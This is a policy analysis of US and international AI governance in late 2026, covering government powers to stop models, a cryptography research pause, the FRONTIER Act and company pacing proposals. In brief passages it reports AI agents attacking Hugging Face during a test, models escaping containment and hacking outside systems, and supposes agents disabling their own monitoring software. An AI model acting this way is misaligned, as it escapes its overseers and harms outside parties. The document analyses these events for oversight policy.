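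No statute required this arrangement, and OpenAI described it as voluntary, but it was hard to refuse two weeks after Lutnick had shut down a competitor's best models. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "should [not] become the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The company accepted it as the quickest route to a full release.

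The government was concerned that GPT-5.6 resembled Mythos in its hacking ability. OpenAI rated the model below its "critical" level for cyber risk. The model had found flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model, so a gradual release was defensible. However, a rule could have set the length of the preview and the reasons for rejecting a customer, and a company that loses a sale because an official dislikes a customer needs some way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government had created "a backdoor licensing regime" out of powers meant for other things.

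### The request to pause cryptography research

The government's next known request concerned research rather than a product. Encryption protects payments, messages and passwords by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on some of this mathematics, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

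The administration asked the companies to pause. The request became public only in early December, although the pauses had apparently begun in the autumn. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had complied. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had stopped.

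On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The statement did not announce a pause. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. According to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026), the companies will not publish their methods.

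The statement does not contradict the reports of a pause, because a company can stop a line of research without announcing it. The companies also said that they had restricted what their internal models could do in this area. They had reason to choose their words carefully. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes them coordinating with the administration to calm markets after a week of conflicting warnings. Most likely, at least some of the research stopped because the government asked.

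The request has no known basis in a law or formal order. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit what customers could do with commercial models, and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Altman supported the government's involvement. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees what.

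The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for the testing framework's rules. Publishing a method for breaking common encryption would help criminals and foreign intelligence services before most organisations had replaced their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves did not expect to finish moving to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

A pause on the research is harder to justify than a delay in publishing it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that foreign companies would do the same work, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. The clearance rule could also shut out foreign cryptographers, perhaps even from their own results. If the pause lasts, attackers may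 know more than American defenders about which systems need replacing first.

### Can the government stop a model?

The Commerce Department needed only one evening to take offline a model that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. This did not require a new law, a court order or agreement from other departments. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name them or explain the legal basis, so the administration may have given orders or firm advice. Even without these reported cases, a company can no longer assume that it alone will decide when to release a model.

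It is much less clear that the government can choose the right model to stop. Lutnick published no standard for when a model is too dangerous, and in mid-June officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. American testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order came only after a private company's report. Anthropic says CAISI researchers later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, it is unclear what level of risk the order was meant to prevent.

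Politics may have played a part. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive by recalling that the Pentagon had thrown the company out. The White House also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over similar capabilities, which suggests that revenge was not the only motive. But OpenAI received a private request before its launch, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after its own. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference came from the models and how much from the companies' relations with Washington.

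Export controls also leave large gaps. They restrict foreigners, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone only because it could not tell which users were foreign. A company with a reliable nationality check could comply with a future letter by cutting off foreigners while continuing to serve Americans, including criminals. The letter also did not prohibit Anthropic from training a model or letting its American staff run it internally.

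Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a problem. If Magma, the company in Karnofsky's plan, received a similar letter during its months of private testing, it could lose part of its alignment team while the untrusted model kept running.

Anthropic wrote in its statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was under an order by then and had an obvious reason to ask for a better procedure, but Amodei had made the same case in an essay days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

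The main argument against a statutory process is that it may be too slow in an emergency. A law could address this by allowing an immediate short suspension and requiring evidence and a hearing soon afterwards, much as the European Commission's interim measures are meant to work. Bills introduced in Congress later in the year took up the idea of a statutory blocking power. Until one becomes law, Just Security may be right that the department has little choice but to send private letters to one company at a time.

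### The grades for stopping models and directing research

The grade for the power to stop a model rises from "none" to "by compulsion". Lutnick lifted his directive after 18 days, but the law behind it remains, and his department has said it may use that law again. The grade covers only access by foreign nationals, and a court could still find that remote use of a model is not an export.

The grade for government direction of research rises from "none" to "by consent". The reported cryptography pause is the clearest case of a government steering what AI companies investigate. Even if those reports are wrong about some companies, Anthropic has publicly promised to assign teams to shared government priorities. The grade would rise again if the NSA made its proposed rules binding.

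| Measure | December 2025 | December 2026 | Basis in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a model | None | By compulsion, for access by foreign nationals | The export control directive of 12 June; legally contested, and with no clear power over training or internal use by Americans |
| Direction of research or development | None | By consent, under pressure | The reported pause in cryptography research at the NSA's request; Anthropic's promise of joint research on AI security |

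## Proposed federal laws and international agreements, late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The federal government's powers over them came from executive orders, export controls and agreements with companies, most of which a later president could drop as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. Members of Congress had proposed statutes that would be harder to undo, AI companies had published their own proposals, and several governments had begun to discuss international rules.

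### The proposals in Congress

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. One part dealt with frontier models, and the rest covered subjects such as jobs, cybersecurity and research. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

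Over the next seven weeks the sponsors reworked the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions, which would change the bill only if a committee or the full House adopted them. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another planned bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

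In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz cancelled a committee vote planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of that month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

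| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, checked by licensed private verifiers | Developers, checked by auditors and, for the very largest, licensed private verifiers | Disputed; leading Democrats want government experts involved |
| Who can stop a model | No section on this | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | The federal government; companies could go to court |
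| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not published |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Not if they regulate the development of models, for three years | Not on transparency, audits or incident reports | Not on certain catastrophic risks |
| Status | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Introduced; not passed by either chamber | Under negotiation |

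### Private verifiers or government laboratories

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to developers and focus more on those who check them. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, and would sort developers by size, using figures that include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
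- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess continuously whether its precautions were good enough.

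These verifiers could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would let them examine how a company uses a model internally, which European and American officials have struggled to do. But they would assess the company's safety system as a whole, and the bill does not require a government laboratory to test each model before customers get it.

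Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could keep their methods current. This is a good answer to Karnofsky's worry that governments struggle to repeal obsolete rules. One weakness, also found in financial auditing, is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier, so a lenient verifier may get more business. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though the penalty would come only after something had gone wrong.

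The standard they would apply is also questionable, since it accepts a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would produce $200 billion of benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass, although few people would choose to live with that risk. In practice, nobody can estimate either the benefits or the risk well, and a developer will usually have better evidence for the benefits.

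Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Klobuchar also wants developers to work with government experts. Government scientists know things about weapons that private verifiers cannot, but Congress would have to fund far more of these scientists. A sensible law could have the laboratories test models for weapons capabilities and private verifiers monitor how companies operate.

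The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are a clear improvement on those in California's SB 53 because they count any loss of control, not only one that kills or injures somebody. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

The bill's coverage has two gaps. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it could not extend the bill to a dangerous model that needed less computing power. And a company that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would fail the revenue test for counting as "large". It could run a powerful model privately for a long time without a published framework or an audit.

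### Emergency orders

The June draft had no section on stopping a model, and the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, recommended against passing it without stronger federal powers and narrower preemption. The FRONTIER Act added emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk using SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, and defines "imminent" as present or impending.

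If a verifier discovers that Magma's agents have been disabling the software that monitors them, and concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, the verifier has 72 hours to tell the secretary. The secretary can then issue a provisional order based on preliminary evidence. If there is time, Magma gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and each renewal requires a new finding. Magma can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and Magma can then go to court.

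One provisional and one final order could suspend Magma's model for at most 135 days. A six-month suspension, the shortest delay in Karnofsky's scenario, would require one renewal, and a 24-month suspension would require seven. The power is better suited to an emergency than to a long programme of alignment research, which would still be voluntary for Magma.

This would be a much better procedure than the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June. The order would state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, Congress would receive a copy, and the restriction could apply to Americans and to training. The Fable controls lasted 18 days. Defying an order for that long could cost $180 million for a single violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

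The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent them from using an export control letter to avoid the hearing. But a secretary could still cite another reason, such as access by foreign spies, so a court might have to decide which reason was the real one.

Two other proposals would create similar powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The requirement for developers would fill a practical gap, because a suspension order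 has no effect if the company cannot carry it out.

The Senate negotiators discussed a power to block a model's release, along with a "duty of care" that would make companies design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The proposal resembles California's vetoed SB 1047 and shares its main difficulty, which is that nobody has agreed what counts as reasonable. Letting an official ask for proof in advance would help, because a developer could learn before a disaster that its precautions were inadequate.

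### The price is preemption

All three main drafts would override some state laws. The June draft would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including California's requirement to disclose training data. It would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

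Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaced.

The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this criticism. It preempts state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports, and its own rules on these subjects are mostly stronger than California's. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the use of AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it could probably continue. But a state could not pass a stricter reporting law after another accident. The sponsors' summary of the July bill also omits the three-year limit.

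A more immediate problem is that large developers would have a year after the FRONTIER Act became law to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the act preempted state laws immediately, a company might spend that year with neither a state nor a federal duty to have a framework. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready. Such a provision would be easy to add and would create little extra work for developers, since they already comply with SB 53.

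The praise comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection compiled by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. Still, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, which had opposed passing the June version, called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. He also expected it would be difficult to pass.

### The new Congress in January

Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so if the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process. The Senate negotiators would lose less progress, because they had not introduced a bill when the talks stalled.

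The change of control will also put Democrats in charge of committees, whose leaders largely decide which bills get hearings and votes. Trahan will be better able to insist on her own version. Government testing may also get more support. In October, Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

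Democrats still won't be able to pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's December 2025 order made clear that he wants to preempt state AI laws. The likely bargain has therefore not changed much. Democrats would accept some preemption in return for federal safety rules, though they can now demand more in exchange.

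### What AI companies and their staff want

In an open letter published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him.

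In November 2026, Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government would be able to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

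Under Trump's framework, officials may see a model only after months of internal use. Amodei's proposed 90-day waiting period would come before the model began to speed up AI research, which is when a misaligned system could first influence its successors. The wait is half the shortest delay that Karnofsky assumed Magma would have. It is long enough to run tests and fix some faults, but probably too short to solve a serious alignment problem.

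A month before Amodei's November plan, Anthropic had asked for less. Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than before. The plan in Amodei's essay is stronger, but what the company tells legislators in private will matter more.

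On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan begins with an agreement among companies, which antitrust law may restrict.

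The limits require a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is attractive because it can keep falling smoothly long after a model has answered every question in an ordinary test correctly.

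Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with his company's own figures and an offer to work together. But he said perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. Using it as a limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan's objection is persuasive enough that perplexity should not be the only limit, though it might still give early warning of an unusually powerful new model.

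### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by burdening smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new company cannot, and a rule that slows every company could protect whichever is ahead.

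The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for regulating only the few companies at the frontier. Its heaviest duties start at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, so they would apply to the largest companies and not to start-ups that might challenge them. Amodei's waiting period would have a partly similar effect, because it would first delay the company with the strongest model while its competitors caught up.

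This reply holds only if the final law keeps such exemptions. It also does not answer Hashim's version of the complaint. Sacks fears that Anthropic will secure too much regulation, while Hashim fears that a weak law backed by the industry could prevent a stronger one. Legislators can address both concerns by checking how each clause would affect Anthropic's business, since a self-interested company can still propose a good rule.

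### Has anything like IAIA appeared?

Karnofsky's hypothetical agency, IAIA, would track AI projects around the world, set standards for them and act against dangerous ones. Several international bodies and agreements now cover small parts of this work.

The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, lets government scientists compare testing methods. It does not keep a register of frontier projects, and China is not a member. Each institute sees mainly what companies choose to show it, and the US government can discourage companies from sharing even that, as it did for a time with the British institute. The European Commission comes closer to tracking frontier projects because developers must notify it of large models, but only if they sell in Europe.

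The most useful addition could be an arrangement between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A warning from China that a Chinese model had escaped would be valuable to the United States, but each government decides what to report, and neither can inspect the other's laboratories.

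Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) noted that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore sign without changing its practices. The EU's Code of Practice is far more detailed and influences companies outside Europe, so the EU has done more to set international standards than any international body has.

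Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and the Chinese government said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The talks still matter because the two countries have nearly all the leading developers and any global limit would need both of them, though so far they have agreed only on a principle.

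On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot make any government join one. A year would also be very fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the IAIA is named after, opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

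No international body can stop a dangerous AI project. The United States can shut down an American company's model, at least for foreigners, and the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but neither can order a Chinese developer to stop training in China. The closest thing to outside pressure is the chip export controls that the United States imposes for its own security. The drastic measures Karnofsky describes, such as cyberattacks on a dangerous project, would depend on individual states deciding to use them.

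Only the weakest version of IAIA exists. Its work is spread across several organisations, including nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute that publicly criticise companies. No organisation has the authority with governments that Karnofsky gave IAIA in most of his scenario.

### The prospect of a government-led project

Companies build all the leading AI models, as they did in 2022, and no government runs a frontier AI project. The American interventions of 2026 restricted what companies did with their models but left the companies in charge of development.

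*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They assumed that someone would build such a system in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished product. A president's power to halt a company's training run would not be enough alone.

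Before the discussion, participants saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but 23 percent of past AI developments, so the answer depended heavily on which precedents seemed relevant. The final estimate was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval from 11 to 61 percent. Policy experts gave 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent. The discussion changed few minds. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, put the chance of a government project developing transformative AI at 13 percent, though its question was somewhat different.

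| Form of government-led project | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories led by the government | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

Participants who expected a project cited competition with China and the government's history of leading ambitious research. Those who doubted it thought that AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise one, and that politicians would prefer private companies or refuse to pay. The events of 2026 support the first group's belief that national security can make Washington act fast. But officials used that power to limit access to models, and showed little sign of wanting to build one. Because the eleven participants disagreed so widely, the estimate mainly shows that planners should not dismiss either outcome.

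If a project did happen, participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it. Combined with the 34 percent chance of a project, that makes the overall chance roughly 16 percent. Under such control, the president would be responsible for many of Magma's decisions, including when to stop training. The FRONTIER Act would be a weak check on him because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

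## Which recommendations to AI companies change

Karnofsky wrote his advice for a company that decides for itself how to test a model and when to release it. American officials have since ordered one company to restrict its models and pressed others to limit releases or research. Parts of the advice no longer fit as a result, but most of it still applies with changes.

| Recommendation | What it assumed about government | Verdict in December 2026 |
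|---|---|---|
| Use a lead to delay release | Only competitors affect the timetable | No longer the company's decision alone |
| Do extra alignment research | Governments take no part | Stands |
| Secure and contain models | The company does most of this itself | Stands |
| Share information selectively | The company decides who learns what | Needs amending |
| Make deals with competitors | Antitrust law leaves enough room | Needs amending |
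| Deploy safe systems protectively | The company picks the users | No longer the company's decision alone |
| Build relationships with governments before a crisis | Officials arrive late and listen to experts | Needs amending |

### Delaying a release

In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma would use a lead of 6 to 24 months to make its model safe. He assumed that Magma would choose the release date and that only a competitor could cut the wait short. Officials can now lengthen the wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, or interrupt a release after it has happened, as they did with Fable 5. But no company is known to have been ordered to release a model early, so a careful developer can still wait longer than anyone asks.

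The advice also focuses too much on the release date. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and an untrusted model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults even if it is never released to customers. A delay should therefore cover internal use as well.

Anthropic has begun to do this. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Two weeks is enough to repeat a standard set of tests, but Amodei wants the law to require 60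 to 90 days. The difference is probably because a company that waits alone bears the whole burden of waiting.

Companies that promise to delay a model can also now face legal penalties for breaking that promise. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) suggested that companies say in advance when they would hold a model back, but he thought these commitments should generally not be binding because nobody could predict the future well enough. California's SB 53 now fines a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A company can still revise the framework, so the law leaves some of the flexibility Karnofsky wanted. But it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, because a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a commitment to six months of testing.

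Karnofsky also worried that shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for refusing to release a profitable but dangerous model. Anthropic now has public shareholders, but it is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other goals against profit. Its share price was up about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays, because it covers only one morning of trading and the delay is short.

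### Alignment research and security

Governments have taken over almost none of the work of aligning models. Federal testers check for hacking, biological and chemical abilities, and the European rules leave each company to assess the risk of losing control of its own model. If Magma doesn't find out whether its model has dangerous aims, probably nobody else will before release. So Karnofsky's advice to put far more into alignment than is needed for commercial success still stands.

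Safety researchers can also do more than they could in 2022. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described many concrete safety projects with clear goals, where researchers once had mostly theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Current models can do both, so researchers can study these failures directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to use a delay for research on the newest models rather than waiting.

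Amodei also proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders such as METR who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes similarly place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

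These evaluators could see a model months before the government does under Trump's testing framework. They could also make internal warnings harder to ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave, so Magma should publish the terms, including whom the evaluators may alert if executives overrule them.

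The advice on security still applies too, and some of it is now legally required. European law requires developers of the largest models to protect them, and California requires large developers to publish how they protect model weights and to follow what they publish. Karnofsky asked for protection against both thieves and the company's own untrusted models. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July showed that companies have had trouble containing their own models.

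Outside testing adds a security risk, because government testers, trusted partners and embedded evaluators all need access, and every new account is a possible way in for a spy. An account may also let somebody tamper with a model, for example by giving it a hidden loyalty, which a developer might notice much later than a theft. Magma can reduce the risk by having outsiders work on its own computers and logging what they do. It should still give them access, because the July accidents happened under the companies' own supervision.

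### Sharing information selectively

Karnofsky wanted Magma to share sensitive findings only with cautious actors, but left open how to decide who counted as cautious. In his scenario, Magma would mostly make that judgment itself, perhaps with advice from IAIA.

Governments now make part of the decision about what information an AI company shares and with whom. Magma would have to notify the European Commission of a large model it plans to sell in Europe, send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report some accidents. It would have to send these documents even if it trusted none of the officials who read them. Governments can also discourage sharing. When the Trump administration asked American developers not to show unreleased models to the British AI Security Institute, it kept information from an organisation that almost any list of cautious actors would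 include.

If the NSA tells Magma that its model has passed the classified hacking threshold, Magma may not be able to explain the result to its own safety staff or to a European regulator. Magma should run its own hacking tests first, so that it has findings it can share without revealing anything about the government's tests.

Magma should therefore decide before training what it must disclose, to whom, and which findings it would ask officials for permission to share. Karnofsky had already suggested preparing legal agreements for sharing information with trusted competitors. Magma now needs to prepare agreements with foreign testing institutes as well.

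His advice to produce public evidence about the danger needs no such change, and matters more than before. The American testing centre stopped publishing reports on American models in 2026, so the public depends heavily on what the companies publish.

### Deals with other companies

Karnofsky hoped that deals between competitors would reduce the pressure to race. He did not discuss antitrust law in his post on the deployment problem, though he raised it in *Racing through a minefield*. In September 2026, a public call for a slowdown led to an antitrust lawsuit within a week.

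On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They trace the alleged coordination to July, when company employees signed a letter about the pressure not to slow down alone.

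The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). American law makes similar distinctions. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement, and courts generally protect companies that lobby together.

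The plaintiffs will first have to prove that an agreement exists, which will be difficult because four executives supported the same idea in public but none is known to have promised the others a particular delay. If the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, the companies' good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding among its members because price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes models dangerous would be making much the same argument. Companies that lose private antitrust cases normally pay three times the damage they caused.

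Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", without necessarily taking part in them. Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting safety work.

Altman is right about much of that work, because companies can compare test methods or warn each other about a flaw without agreeing on what to sell or when. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But Amodei also wants companies to limit how fast AI improves. If Magma and its nearest competitor each promised to hold their next model for three months, they would be agreeing on what customers want them to compete over. In 2022, Lifland and Siegmann proposed a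 bargain in which companies deploy whichever system proves most aligned. It would face the same problem, since the companies whose systems were not chosen would have agreed not to sell them.

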